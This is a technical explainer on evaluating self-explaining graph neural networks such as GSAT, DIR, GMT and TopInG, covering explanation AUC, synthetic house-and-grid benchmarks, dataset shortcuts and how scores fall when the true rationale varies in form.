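# Evaluating intrinsic graph explainers when the true rationale takes several forms

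## Graph networks that explain their own predictions

A graph is a set of nodes joined in pairs by edges. Atoms and their chemical bonds form a graph, as do people and their friendships. In graph classification, a model assigns a single label to a whole graph, such as whether a molecule causes mutations. The usual model is a graph neural network, which computes a vector for each node from its neighbours' vectors and uses the resulting vectors to predict the label. Such networks can be accurate, but a chemist cannot tell from the vectors which atoms led to the label.

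An intrinsic explainer is a graph neural network that selects a subgraph, meaning some of the edges and the nodes they join, and then predicts from the selection. Such networks are also called self-explainable, self-interpretable or intrinsically interpretable. The selection, given as a subgraph or a list of edge scores, is the network's explanation. Users hope the explanation matches the rationale, the subgraph that determines the graph's true label under the rule that generated the data. The two can differ, so the explanation needs testing.

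### Message passing

Take a graph with six nodes, A to F, and six edges. Nodes A, B and C form a triangle, and a tail runs from C through D and E to F. If a graph counts as positive exactly when it contains a triangle, then the triangle is this graph's rationale.

Graph neural networks work by message passing. In each round, every node updates its vector using its own previous vector and those of its neighbours. As a simple example, suppose each vector is a single number, every node starts at 1, and each round adds the neighbours' numbers to the node's own. After one round, A, B, D and E are at 3, C is at 4 and F is at 2. After two rounds, A, B and D are at 10, C is at 13, E is at 8 and F is at 5. A and D still have the same number, although only A is in the triangle. They differ after the third round, when A is at 33 and D is at 31. Each round brings in information from one step farther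 away, so nodes in different surroundings can have the same value until there have been enough rounds to distinguish them.

A real network starts from features such as the type of atom, stores a vector at each node instead of a single number, and applies learned functions in each round. It labels the whole graph by summing or averaging the node vectors and feeding the result to a final layer.

### An extractor and a classifier

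Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, write an intrinsic explainer as g(G) = f(q(G)). Here G is the input graph, q is an extractor that picks out part of it, and f is a classifier that predicts from that part. In most current designs the extractor runs message passing over the input and then, for every edge, feeds the vectors of the two end nodes into a small network that outputs a score between 0 and 1. For the triangle graph it might produce these:

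| Edge | In the triangle? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | yes | 0.9 |
| B–C | yes | 0.8 |
| A–C | yes | 0.4 |
| C–D | no | 0.8 |
| D–E | no | 0.3 |
| E–F | no | 0.1 |

Many classifiers weight each message by its edge's score. Node C, which reached 4 in the first round of the plain network, now gets its own 1 plus 0.4 from A, 0.8 from B and 0.8 from D, so it reaches 3. Low-scoring edges still carry messages, but weaker ones. Keeping only the edges above a threshold, or the k highest-scoring ones, gives a person a subgraph to look at instead of a list of numbers.

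A post-hoc explainer, by contrast, explains a network that has already been trained. It leaves the network unchanged and searches for the subgraph that best preserves the network's output, so it works on any model, including one already in use. *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* (Miao, Liu and Li, 2022) raises two objections. First, the network was trained only on complete graphs, so its output on a subgraph may be a poor measure of how much label information the subgraph contains. Second, a search that optimizes hard enough to get good outputs anyway can end up selecting features that happen to separate the training labels.

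Miao and colleagues tested this with ten random seeds, training a separate network for each. One of their datasets was Mutag, a set of molecules whose annotation (the edges or nodes marked as the correct explanation) consists of the NO₂ and NH₂ groups in mutagenic molecules. Two post-hoc methods, PGExplainer and GraphMask, found good explanations in the first five to ten passes over the data, then lost them as their training loss kept falling. Without annotated data, a user would have no way to know when to stop training. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement with the annotation, PGExplainer averaged 60.91 on Mutag (standard deviation 17.10), while GSAT, Miao and colleagues' own intrinsic explainer, averaged 99.60 (standard deviation 0.51).

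The comparison favours GSAT more than it favours intrinsic explainers as a class. In the same experiment the intrinsic explainer DIR managed only 64.44 on Mutag, with an even larger deviation of 28.81. Post-hoc methods have improved since then, too. In the tests that Xin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *TopInG*, ran, a post-hoc method called Mage scored 99.57 on Mutag and 96.03 on a second set of molecules, Benzene. GSAT scored 99.38 and 91.57 on the backbone GIN. (A backbone is the underlying network architecture on which an explainer is built.)

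Intrinsic explainers are also harder to compare than post-hoc ones. Several post-hoc explainers can be applied to the same trained network, so that only the explanations differ. Each intrinsic explainer is its own network, so comparing two of them mixes differences in explanation with differences in everything else the networks learned. Proszewska and Siddharth (2026) observe that existing evaluation frameworks mostly assume a single shared network, and that evaluation of intrinsic explainers remains underdeveloped.

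### What the training rewards

The training data contain graphs and labels but no rationales, so the extractor has to learn what to select from indirect pressure. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, put the usual objective in one line. Choose the explanation S so as to maximise

I(S; Y) − β R(S).

I(S; Y) is the mutual information between the explanation S and the label Y, the number of bits by which seeing S reduces uncertainty about Y. R(S) is a penalty that grows as the explanation grows, and β sets the penalty's weight.

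The penalty is needed because the whole graph always contains at least as much information about the label as any part of it. Suppose that half of all graphs are positive, so that the label carries one bit, and that R is the share of edges kept. With β = 0.2, always keeping all six edges scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, while keeping three edges that still determine the label scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. With β = 0, the two would tie, and the extractor would not be rewarded for leaving edges out.

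Nobody can compute the mutual information exactly for realistic graphs, so training minimises cross-entropy, the standard penalty for giving the true label a low probability. Miao and colleagues justify this by showing that lowering the cross-entropy raises a lower bound on I(S; Y).

Designs differ mainly in how they penalise the explanation. Some penalise its size, for instance through the mean edge score, which is 3.3 / 6 = 0.55 for the table above. Others penalise I(S; G), the information that the explanation gives about the input graph. *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* (2026) states both as limits on maximising I(S; Y), where either S has at most K edges or I(S; G) stays below a bound γ. According to Tai and colleagues, graph attention networks, which weight neighbours by learned attention, train on the classification loss with no penalty.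 Causal designs add terms that test whether the prediction stays the same when the rest of the graph changes.

Miao and colleagues prefer to limit information because the groups of atoms that determine a molecule's solubility can differ in size and appear in several places in one molecule. The groups that make a molecule soluble in water, such as −OH and −NH₂, are similar in size, but those that make it insoluble range from a single chlorine atom to −C₁₀H₉. A cap of K edges that suits one molecule will cut into the relevant group in another or leave room for irrelevant bonds. A limit on information does not directly constrain size or connectedness, and GSAT imposes it by adding randomness.

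### How DIR, GSAT and GMT select edges

*Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced DIR to deal with shortcuts. In synthetic benchmarks, a motif, which is a small fixed pattern, is often attached to a base graph that is irrelevant to the label. If most training graphs that contain a house motif also have a tree-shaped base graph, a network can do well by recognising trees. DIR's extractor scores each edge by the dot product of its two end nodes' vectors, squeezed into the range 0 to 1, and keeps a fixed share of the edges, for example the top 40%. It stores the leftover part of every graph in a memory bank. During training it pairs each selected part with leftovers from other graphs, computes the loss for each pairing, and minimises the average loss plus a multiple of the variance across pairings. The variance term favours parts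 that determine the label by themselves, because their loss stays much the same whatever surrounds them. A second classifier, trained on the leftovers alone, learns the shortcut during training and is not used at test time. Wu and colleagues scored DIR by Precision@5, the share of the five top-scoring edges that belong to the annotation. On their synthetic Spurious-Motif data, where a parameter b controls how often the base graph matches the label in training, DIR reached 0.255 at b = 0.5, meaning roughly one in four of those edges was right, and the best competitor reached 0.207.

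In GSAT, which appeared the same year, the extractor turns each edge's score into a probability p, and each training pass keeps the edge with that probability. The sampling is smoothed so that training can still adjust p by gradient descent. The information penalty pushes every p towards a preset value below 1, so by default every edge is sometimes dropped. If dropping an edge hurts the prediction, the classification loss pushes that edge's p back up towards 1. Edges that do not matter for the label stay random and so tell the classifier little about the input. To get an explanation, users rank the edges by p and take as many from the top as they want. When Miao and colleagues replaced the random sampling with fixed weights, explanation quality fell more than in any other variant they tried.

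Chen, Bian and colleagues (2024), in *How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?*, criticized how the classifier uses the scores. If scores are probabilities, the right prediction is the average of the classifier's outputs over all the subgraphs that the coins could produce. The triangle graph has 2⁶ = 64 of these, and a realistic graph has far too many to list. Designs that weight messages by the scores instead make one prediction from the average graph, and the two predictions generally differ when there is more than one round of message passing. For example, a message might travel from node E to F and return in the next round. If the edge has probability 0.5, it exists in half the subgraphs, where the message returns at full strength, so the average is 0.5. In the weighted graph, the message is halved in each direction, which leaves 0.25.

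Their design, GMT, has two versions. GMT-sam samples several subgraphs, predicts from each and averages the predictions. Once the extractor is trained, it is frozen and a fresh classifier is trained that needs only one pass. GMT-lin needs less compute and applies the scores in a single round of message passing, using the plain graph in the others. On Spurious-Motif with b = 0.5 and the GIN backbone, GSAT's explanations scored 74.49, GMT-lin's 76.06 and GMT-sam's 85.50. At b = 0.9, GMT-lin scored higher than GMT-sam, 80.57 to 73.49, and GSAT scored 65.25. GMT-sam's whole lead in accuracy at b = 0.5 comes from the fresh classifier, which raised its accuracy from 46.85% to 60.09%. The same retraining did not improve GSAT's accuracy. It helps to check which version a later comparison means by "GMT", since Xin and colleagues, for example, compare against GMT-lin.

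Results also vary between laboratories. In the same two settings and with the same backbone, Miao and colleagues reported 78.45 and 71.97 for GSAT, while Chen and colleagues obtained 74.49 and 65.25. A lead of three or four points between results from different papers is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

### Explanation AUC

Nearly all the scores above are explanation AUCs (areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The explanation AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen annotated edge scores above a randomly chosen unannotated one, with ties counted as half. Papers usually multiply it by 100.

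For the triangle graph, the annotation consists of A–B, B–C and A–C. Pairing each of these with each of the three unannotated tail edges gives nine pairs. A–B, at 0.9, scores higher than all three tail edges, for 3 points. B–C, at 0.8, ties with C–D and scores higher than the other two, for 2.5. A–C, at 0.4, scores lower than C–D and higher than the other two, for 2. The total is 7.5 out of 9, so the AUC is 0.833.

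Only the order of the edge scores matters, so halving every score in the table would not change the result. An extractor that gives every edge the same score gets exactly 0.5. A value well below 0.5 means that the extractor tends to score the wrong edges above the right ones. For example, DIR got 32.35 out of 100 (about 0.32) in Miao and colleagues' test on MNIST-75sp, a set of handwritten digits converted into graphs.

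With several graphs, one can compute the AUC within each graph and average the results, or pool the edges of all graphs and compute it once. If a second triangle graph had scores a tenth of those in the table, each graph alone would still have an AUC of 0.833. In the pool, however, the second graph's triangle edges, at 0.09 or less, would score below even the weakest tail edge of the first graph, and the AUC would be 24 / 36 = 0.667. Pooling thus penalises an explainer whose confidence varies from graph to graph, even if it ranks the edges within each graph equally well. Anyone reporting an AUC over several graphs should state which method they used.

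An explainer can also have a respectable AUC when its explanations look poor. In a large base graph, unannotated edges far outnumber annotated ones, so even if only a small fraction of them score high, they can take up many of the top ranks. Chen and colleagues report several measures for the same runs. On Spurious-Motif with b = 0.5, GSAT had an AUC of 74.49, but only 46.69% of its top five edges were right, and its average precision, which averages the precision at the rank of each annotated edge, was 28.43. For GMT-sam the three figures were 85.50, 56.56 and 52.75. GMT-sam scored higher on all three, but how good either explainer looks depends heavily on the measure. Precision matters more for a user who will look only at the top few edges.

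### Plausible and faithful explanations

Explanation AUC measures plausibility, which is agreement between an explanation and the annotation. Faithfulness is agreement between an explanation and what the model uses. The extractor's scores can match the annotation while misidentifying what the classifier uses, and AUC cannot detect this because it is computed without the prediction.

Suppose that every positive graph in the training data happens to have a tail of three edges and that no negative graph does. An intrinsic explainer trained on these data gives 0.9 to each triangle edge and 0.3 to each tail edge, so its AUC is 1. But the tail edges still carry messages at 0.3 of full strength, and the classifier may have learned to respond to those alone. In that case, the prediction stays positive when the triangle is broken but flips when the tail is shortened, so the explanation is plausible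 but unfaithful. If the same classifier had an extractor with the scores reversed, the AUC would drop to 0, but the explanation would be faithful. It would also be more useful to someone checking the model, because it would reveal the shortcut.

Published results suggest that a model may get better at finding the motif without getting better at using it. Miao and colleagues trained GSAT on Spurious-Motif with b = 0.5, both from scratch and starting from a trained GIN network. Starting from the trained network raised explanation AUC from 78.45 to 85.55 but lowered accuracy on the three-class task from 52.74% to 46.62%. This does not prove that the explanations were unfaithful, because a classifier can use the right edges badly, but it does mean that a higher AUC doesn't guarantee better use of the motif.

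Testing faithfulness requires changing the graph and checking whether the prediction changes. Under Azzolin and colleagues' definition, the prediction should stay the same when the rest of the graph varies and should change when the explanation itself varies.

### When the rationale varies

In the triangle example, one pattern decides every positive label, but in chemistry the deciding pattern often varies. Xin and colleagues point out that molecules with the same bioactivity can owe it to different functional groups, the clusters of atoms that govern how a molecule behaves. The key part may be an aromatic ring in one molecule, a sulfonamide group in another and a heterocyclic compound in a third, all with the same pharmacological effect. Xin and colleagues also give a social example, in which one user is influential because they have many contacts and another because they connect two otherwise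 separate communities.

In cases like these the rationale is varied, or "variform" in Xin and colleagues' term, because it differs in number, size or shape between graphs of one class. This changes what an extractor must do to score well. An extractor that has learned to highlight aromatic rings will do well on the molecules where the ring is responsible and badly on those where the sulfonamide group is. Both kinds of molecule have the same label, so the label can't be used to tell them apart, and an average over the class can hide the difference in performance.

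Xin and colleagues argue that existing intrinsic explainers assume, explicitly or implicitly, that rationales are nearly the same throughout a class. This is not obviously true of GSAT, which Miao and colleagues built to avoid assumptions about the size and connectedness of rationales. It reached an AUC of 83.36 on MNIST-75sp, where the annotated region differs in size from one digit to the next. They also show it picking out separate house motifs in graphs where the label depends on whether there are two or three. But handling different sizes of one kind of pattern may be easier than handling different patterns that share a label, and the bioactivity case mostly requires the latter. This ability is hard to measure on molecules because their true rationales are seldom known edge by edge. Xin and colleagues' evidence of the difficulty comes from synthetic graphs, where they could control how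 much the rationale varied.

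## Building test graphs whose rationale varies

To build a synthetic test, a designer generates a random base graph, attaches one or more motifs to it, and sets the label by a rule about the motifs. The designer then knows which edges form each graph's rationale and can make the rationale vary. Graphs of one class can contain motifs of different shapes or sizes, or different numbers of copies of a motif, and the rule can join motifs with a logical AND or OR. The designer can also make one kind of base graph more common in one class than in another, which gives the network a shortcut without changing the rationale.

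Most of the datasets below use a Barabási–Albert (BA) graph as the base. It grows one node at a time, and each new node connects to m existing nodes, with a higher probability for those that already have many edges. With m = 1 the result is a tree (a connected graph without cycles), while higher values of m produce cycles. The most common motifs are the house, which is a square with a triangle on top, and the 3×3 grid, which has nine nodes and 12 edges that form four squares. In the software library PyTorch Geometric, the house has 5 nodes and 6 edges.

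### One motif for each class

BA-2Motifs is the simplest of these datasets. PyTorch Geometric's version has 1,000 graphs, half with a house motif and half with a five-node cycle, and the motif determines the label. The rationale is the same throughout each class. A house is a five-node cycle plus one edge, so a network can separate the classes by detecting that edge or the triangle it closes.

*GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) introduced BA-HouseGrid to avoid this overlap. A grid contains no triangle, so it cannot contain a house, and a house has too few nodes to contain a grid. Its version has 2,000 graphs, split evenly between the two classes. Each graph has a base of 80 nodes and two to five motifs, which have the same shape throughout a class.

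*Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index* (Bui, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) uses a later dataset, also called BA-HouseGrid, of 10,000 graphs that each contain a single motif and average only 27 nodes. Anyone comparing two BA-HouseGrid scores should first check the graph sizes to see which version was used, because only Amara and colleagues' version has a varied rationale.

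### Joining motifs with AND and OR

Bui and colleagues also describe two datasets with logical rules, again with 10,000 graphs each. In BA-HouseAndGrid, a graph is positive if it contains both a house and a grid. In BA-HouseOrGrid, it needs at least one of them. According to Xin and colleagues, each motif appears at most once per graph.

Under AND, every positive graph has the same rationale, a separate house and grid with 18 edges in total, and an explainer has to find both. Under OR, some positive graphs contain only a house, some contain only a grid, and the rest contain both, although either is enough for the positive label. Only the OR dataset reproduces the difficulty of the bioactivity example, where different structures lead to the same label.

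Earlier benchmarks used some of these ideas. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022), by Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, describes four datasets, including Grid-House, which uses the AND rule. Stars attaches one to four star-shaped motifs to each graph. Its base is an Erdős–Rényi graph, in which every pair of nodes has the same chance of an edge, because a BA graph can produce stars of its own. House-Color attaches one to three houses to a base whose nodes have random colours. The BA-Multi-Shapes dataset, documented in Debian's *ba_multi_shapes.py*, adds a wheel to the house and grid and labels 1,000 graphs by the combination present.

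### Varying the number of copies

Xin and colleagues built BA-HouseOrGrid-nRnd to vary shape and number together. Half the graphs have label 0. For a positive graph, the generator picks a number i between 1 and n and plants i houses, i grids, or i of both. That makes 3n types of positive graph. Each has probability 1/(6n), so together they account for 3n × 1/(6n) = 1/2 of the data. With n = 2, each type has probability 1/12:

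| Planted motifs | Probability | Nodes in motifs | Annotated edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 house | 1/12 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 grid | 1/12 | 9 | 12 |
| 1 house and 1 grid | 1/12 | 14 | 18 |
| 2 houses | 1/12 | 10 | 12 |
| 2 grids | 1/12 | 18 | 24 |
| 2 houses and 2 grids | 1/12 | 28 | 36 |

The last column counts every edge inside a planted motif but not the edges that connect motifs to the base. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (Agarwal, Queen and colleagues, 2023) uses the same convention. This convention marks all the copies of a motif, although under an OR rule a single house is enough to make the graph positive.

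When houses and grids appear together, they appear in equal numbers, so no graph has one house and two grids. This excludes two combinations for n = 2 and twelve for n = 4. A tester could generate the missing combinations to use as unseen positives, since the OR rule gives them a clear label. Varying n also lets a tester train on one range of counts and test on another, as Xin and colleagues did by training at n = 4.

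Raising n makes the rationales larger as well as more varied. The average positive graph has 6(n + 1) annotated edges, which is 12 for n = 1, 18 for n = 2 and 42 for n = 6. The motifs' average number of nodes also grows, from about 9 to about 33, so the positive graphs outgrow the negative ones unless the designer adjusts the base. If an explainer's score falls as n rises, the cause could be the variety, the larger rationale or the larger difference in size between classes.

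A designer could use the table to separate these. One grid has 12 annotated edges, the same as two houses together, and nearly the same number of nodes. The designer could compare a dataset in which every positive graph has one grid with another in which half the positive graphs have one grid and half have two houses. The number of edges to find would stay the same, and only the form of the rationale would vary.

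### Correlating the base graph with the label

Each graph in Wu and colleagues' Spurious-Motif consists of a motif and a base. The motif is a cycle, a house or a "crane", and it alone determines which of three labels the graph has. The base is a tree, a ladder or a wheel, and each motif has a matching base. In training, a graph gets the matching base with probability b and each of the other two with probability (1 − b)/2. The base is independent of the label at b = 1/3, while at b = 0.9 it matches the motif in 90% of training graphs.

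A network that looks only at the base can therefore reach a training accuracy of b, or 90% at b = 0.9. In the test set, the generator pairs bases and motifs at random, so the same network would be right a third of the time. But each class has only one motif, so Spurious-Motif does not test whether an explainer can handle a varied rationale.

The test graphs are also larger than the training graphs, averaging 88.7 nodes instead of 25.4, because Wu and colleagues added large bases to the test set. A network that fails on the test set may have relied on the base's type, or it may have learned the motif and failed to find it in a graph more than three times as large. Regenerating the test set with bases of the original size would isolate the effect of the shortcut.

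Wu and colleagues also describe a shortcut that cannot be separated from the rationale. Suppose a graph contains several houses joined in a ring, and houses often form rings while other motifs rarely do. The ring is irrelevant to the label but is partly made of the houses. Splitting the graph into a relevant and an irrelevant subgraph would break either the houses or the ring, so they place such cases outside the scope of their method.

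### Checking for accidental shortcuts

Spurious-Motif contains a shortcut on purpose. Other datasets may contain one that nobody intended, and in synthetic graphs the likeliest are cycles and size.

If the base is a tree, every cycle belongs to a motif. In Tree-Cycles, an older node-classification dataset, 80 six-node cycles are attached to a balanced binary tree, so an explainer can score well by highlighting any cycle, whatever its length. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) lists the way such data are generated among the pitfalls of evaluation.

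Average node and edge counts are enough to check for a tree base. A connected graph with V nodes needs V − 1 edges to hold together, and every further edge closes a cycle, so E − V + 1 is the number of extra edges. A five-node cycle has one extra edge, a house has two and a grid has four. Subtracting the motifs' share from the averages that Bui and colleagues report leaves the base's share:

| Dataset | Nodes | Edges | Extra edges | In the motifs | In the base |
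|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | 25.00 | 25.48 | 1.48 | 1.5 | about 0 |
| BA-HouseGrid | 26.97 | 28.95 | 2.98 | 3 | about 0 |
| BA-HouseAndGrid | 29.42 | 41.01 | 12.59 | 4 | 8.6 |
| BA-HouseOrGrid | 24.73 | 34.31 | 10.58 | 2 | 8.6 |

The calculation assumes that the classes are equally common and that one edge ties each motif to the base. It also assumes that positive graphs under OR divide evenly between house, grid and both, and that negative graphs under AND divide evenly between house, grid and neither. The last assumption matters because descriptions of the negative graphs differ. Xin and colleagues write that negative graphs under AND contain one type of motif, while Bui and colleagues give label 0 to every graph without both motifs. If every negative graph had exactly one motif, the base's share would be 8.1, which would no longer match the OR dataset. The counts therefore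 fit Bui and colleagues' wording better.

The bases in BA-2Motifs and in the small version of BA-HouseGrid are trees. In both datasets a network can recognise a house by its triangle, which contains only three of the six annotated edges, so a high explanation score may show only that the explainer can find cycles. A tree base would also weaken the AND rule, because a network could separate the classes by counting four-node cycles without recognising either motif. *Do graph neural network states contain graph properties?* (2024) points out that a grid has four of these cycles, a house has one, and a graph with both has five.

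Bases with cycles have the opposite problem, because they can contain motifs by accident. The average base in BA-HouseOrGrid has about 20 nodes and 28 edges. With edges placed uniformly at random, a base of that size would contain about six houses on average, counting every set of six edges that forms one. BA graphs are not uniform, so the true number will differ, but many graphs with label 0 probably contain an accidental house. The 80-node bases of the original BA-HouseGrid have well over 300 edges, and the same calculation gives thousands of accidental houses.

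Accidental houses make the stated rule false for those graphs, yet Bui and colleagues report 100% accuracy on BA-HouseOrGrid for two kinds of network, GCN and GIN. A network that responded to every house, including accidental ones, could not achieve that. The networks could be using graph size instead. If every base has 20 nodes, a negative graph has 20 nodes and a positive one has 25, 29 or 34, so a threshold at 22 would classify all of them correctly. Under the AND rule, negative graphs would have at most 29 nodes and positive graphs 34. A network that sums its node vectors can easily detect these differences.

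But the networks probably do not rely on size alone. Bui and colleagues' post-hoc explainer located the planted motifs in BA-HouseOrGrid almost perfectly, and a network that merely counted nodes would not have led it to favor them. A single edge connects each planted motif to the base graph, which may be enough to distinguish planted motifs from accidental ones. The published averages pool both classes, so they cannot settle the question. Designers should report node, edge and cycle counts for each class separately.

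A designer can also train a simple classifier on those counts alone. If the classifier is nearly as accurate as the graph network, high accuracy on the dataset is no evidence that a network has found the rationale. To avoid accidental motifs, the designer can search each base graph for the motif before planting anything, and discard the graph if it contains one. This search is quick for a five-node motif.

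It also helps to check that the backbone can do the task. In Bui and colleagues' tests, the graph attention network GAT reached only 51.1% accuracy on both the AND and the OR dataset, no better than guessing, so they left it out of their synthetic experiments. A likely reason is that GAT replaces each node's vector with a weighted average of its neighbours' transformed vectors, with weights that sum to 1. If all nodes start with the same features, every average is the same, and the network cannot distinguish a house from a tree.

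### Making negative graphs by breaking motifs

A more direct way to remove the size shortcut is to make negative graphs by damaging positive ones. Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, did this with ShapeGGen, a configurable graph generator. They made two datasets of 750 graphs, one with triangles as motifs and one with pentagons. They made each negative graph by generating a positive one and removing a random edge from every motif. Positive and negative graphs therefore have the same distribution of node counts, and their edge counts differ only by the number of motifs.

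The same method would improve BA-HouseOrGrid-nRnd. Negative graphs would contain damaged houses and grids in the same numbers as the intact ones in positive graphs, so an explainer could no longer succeed by highlighting whatever is attached to the base. For example, removing the edge shared by a house's square and triangle leaves a five-node cycle, so the network would have to detect one missing edge. The designer could also equalise the edge counts by adding an edge to the base, as long as it did not complete another motif.

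Zhang and colleagues varied three of ShapeGGen's settings: the probability of connections, the number of subgraphs that contain a motif, and the size of those subgraphs. They divided each dataset into four parts along each setting, to train on one part and test on the others. The size setting must refer to the motif's surroundings, because a triangle motif always has three edges. Their graphs therefore differ in how many copies of the rationale they contain and in what surrounds those copies, but not in the motif's shape. A fully varied rationale would need several motif shapes under one label.

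### Annotating graphs that lack a motif

In BA-2Motifs, BA-HouseGrid and Spurious-Motif, every class has its own motif, so every graph has something to annotate. In BA-HouseOrGrid, a graph has label 0 because it contains neither motif, and no edge in it is responsible for that. The same difficulty is less obvious under the AND rule. A graph with only a house has label 0 because it lacks a grid, and annotating the house would be a mistake, since removing it would not change the label. When a graph has a negative label because its motif is broken, the label can be traced to the removed edge, but an extractor can score only edges that are still in the graph.

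One solution is to leave such graphs out. Bui and colleagues compute explanation scores only for test graphs that have a known explanation and that the network classifies correctly. Xin and colleagues do not say how they handle label-0 graphs in BA-HouseOrGrid-nRnd, although these make up half the data.

The choice can change the explanation AUC considerably. A graph with no annotated edges has no pairs to compare, so its own AUC is undefined. If the evaluator pools the edges of all graphs, the negative graph's edges all count as unannotated. For example, the triangle graph from the first section had an AUC of 7.5/9 = 0.833. Suppose its explanation stays the same and a negative graph with three edges is added. If the extractor gives each new edge a score of 0.85, only the triangle edge with score 0.9 ranks above them, and the pooled AUC falls to 10.5/18 = 0.583. If it gives each new edge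 0.05, all three triangle edges rank above them, and the pooled AUC rises to 16.5/18 = 0.917.

Including negative graphs thus rewards an extractor for giving low scores where there is no motif. Such low scoring may be desirable, but it is different from locating a rationale, and the subgraphs selected by designs that always keep a fixed share of the edges cannot show it. The clearest report would give the AUC for annotated graphs and, separately, the distribution of edge scores in unannotated graphs.

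### How much the rationale varies in molecules

The rationales in Mutag and Benzene, the two molecular datasets that appear most often in this literature, vary less than one might expect. In Mutag, as Xin and colleagues note, each annotated NO₂ or NH₂ group is two edges that share a node. The groups differ in their atoms, and a molecule can have more than one, but the shape is always the same. In Benzene, which Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues introduced in 2020, the task is to detect benzene rings in 12,000 molecules. Every ring is a cycle of six carbon atoms, and only the number of rings varies. Neither dataset combines different shapes under one label, as BA-HouseOrGrid does.

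The annotations also differ in certainty. In Benzene, a molecule's label is defined by whether it contains the ring, so the rationale is known exactly. Mutag's labels record whether a compound causes mutations in *Salmonella* bacteria, but the annotation rests on the chemical judgement that NO₂ and NH₂ are responsible. A compound may be mutagenic for some other reason, and an explainer that found that reason would lose points.

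Amara and colleagues removed half of the edges in Mutag at random, trained the network further on the damaged graphs, and found that accuracy fell only to 85%, from about 91%. A two-edge group has a one in four chance of surviving such a removal intact, so the network must often have predicted correctly without a complete annotated group. The label can therefore be predicted from much less than the annotated structure, which makes disagreement with the annotation hard to interpret. The annotation may still be right, since the atoms remain when their bonds are removed and the network can still use the presence of nitrogen and oxygen.

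How much the rationale varies can also depend on how a dataset is annotated, even when the dataset itself is fixed. For the handwritten digits of MNIST-75sp, Bui and colleagues annotate the 15 brightest patches of every image, so the explanation covers the same number of nodes for a 1 as for an 8. In Miao and colleagues' version, the annotated region varied in size. As with BA-HouseGrid, readers can't tell from the dataset's name alone whether the rationale varies.

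## The measured fall in explanation scores

Xin and colleagues compared TopInG, their own intrinsic explainer, with seven earlier explainers. On the simplest house-and-grid dataset, the best earlier intrinsic explainer, GSAT, had an explanation AUC of 98.55. On the most varied dataset for which they give figures, its AUC fell to 76.02, although it still classified more than 95% of the graphs correctly.

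### The explainers and their settings

The earlier explainers are the post-hoc methods GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, MatchExplainer and Mage, and the intrinsic explainers DIR, GSAT and GMT-lin. TopInG adds a training term that favors selecting a subgraph whose connected pieces and cycles differ from those in the rest of the graph.

The default backbone is GIN with two rounds of message passing. Xin and colleagues also ran GSAT, GMT-lin and TopInG on CINpp, in which cycles send and receive messages as nodes and edges do. They limited the cycles to five nodes because that covers most of the motifs in their data. CINpp is therefore given the triangles and squares that make up houses and grids, which GIN has to infer from the nodes.

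For the datasets with Barabási–Albert bases, they used 80% of the graphs for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. For Spurious-Motif and the molecules they kept the default splits. In each run they kept the model from the epoch (one pass over the training data) with the highest validation accuracy, and broke ties by choosing the lowest validation loss. This selection does not use the annotation, so a user without annotated data could do the same. The reported scores are averages over five random seeds.

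The earlier explainers ran with their recommended settings, which come from work on other datasets. For TopInG, Xin and colleagues chose the best-performing weight for the topological term, in line with a sensitivity study on BA-HouseAndGrid, one of the datasets in the comparison. Tuning may therefore have given TopInG a small advantage.

### From one motif to two

The table gives the explanation AUCs of the intrinsic explainers on the four house-and-grid datasets, with standard deviations across seeds. Xin and colleagues give no figures for DIR or GMT-lin on the last dataset.

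| Explainer | Backbone | HouseGrid | HouseAndGrid | HouseOrGrid | HouseOrGrid-2Rnd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIR | GIN | 65.50 ± 15.31 | 64.96 ± 14.31 | 59.71 ± 21.56 | – |
| GMT-lin | GIN | 85.68 ± 2.79 | 76.12 ± 7.47 | 74.36 ± 5.41 | – |
| GSAT | GIN | 98.55 ± 0.59 | 92.92 ± 2.03 | 83.56 ± 3.57 | 76.02 ± 3.64 |
| TopInG | GIN | 99.24 ± 0.66 | 95.35 ± 0.95 | 88.56 ± 2.04 | 88.74 ± 1.70 |
| GMT-lin | CINpp | 93.68 ± 4.79 | 85.08 ± 3.85 | 67.91 ± 5.10 | – |
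| GSAT | CINpp | 91.04 ± 6.59 | 95.17 ± 2.46 | 69.30 ± 2.48 | 75.98 ± 7.09 |
| TopInG | CINpp | 99.87 ± 0.13 | 100.00 ± 0.00 | 100.00 ± 0.00 | 100.00 ± 0.00 |

On GIN, GSAT's score falls at every step, and its share of wrongly ordered edge pairs rises from under 2% to 24%. Chance differences between seeds are unlikely to explain the three drops, because each is more than three times its standard error (the uncertainty left after averaging five seeds).

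Variation in the rationale cannot explain the first drop, of 5.6 points, because every positive graph under the AND rule has the same rationale. But the rationale is now in two separate pieces, and the negative graphs no longer have a motif that determines their label. If Xin and colleagues used Bui and colleagues' version of BA-HouseGrid, the base may also have changed from a tree to a graph with cycles. They cite Amara and colleagues' version, but their description of the dataset gives no graph sizes.

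The second drop, of 9.4 points, is better evidence that variety matters. The AND and OR datasets have similar bases, and the average rationale shrinks from 18 annotated edges to 12, so a growing rationale cannot be the cause. But the number of forms the rationale can take rises from one to three (a house, a grid, or both). Scores also fall at this step for GSAT on CINpp, by 25.9 points, and for TopInG on GIN, by 6.8 points. Some of the loss may come from the scoring, since the annotation marks both motifs in a graph where either would be enough.

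The other two explainers provide weaker evidence. On GIN, GMT-lin loses 9.6 points at the first step, where the rationale does not vary, and only 1.8 at the second, well within the variation between seeds. DIR never scores more than 16 points above chance on these datasets, and its standard deviations are so large that its decline could easily be noise.

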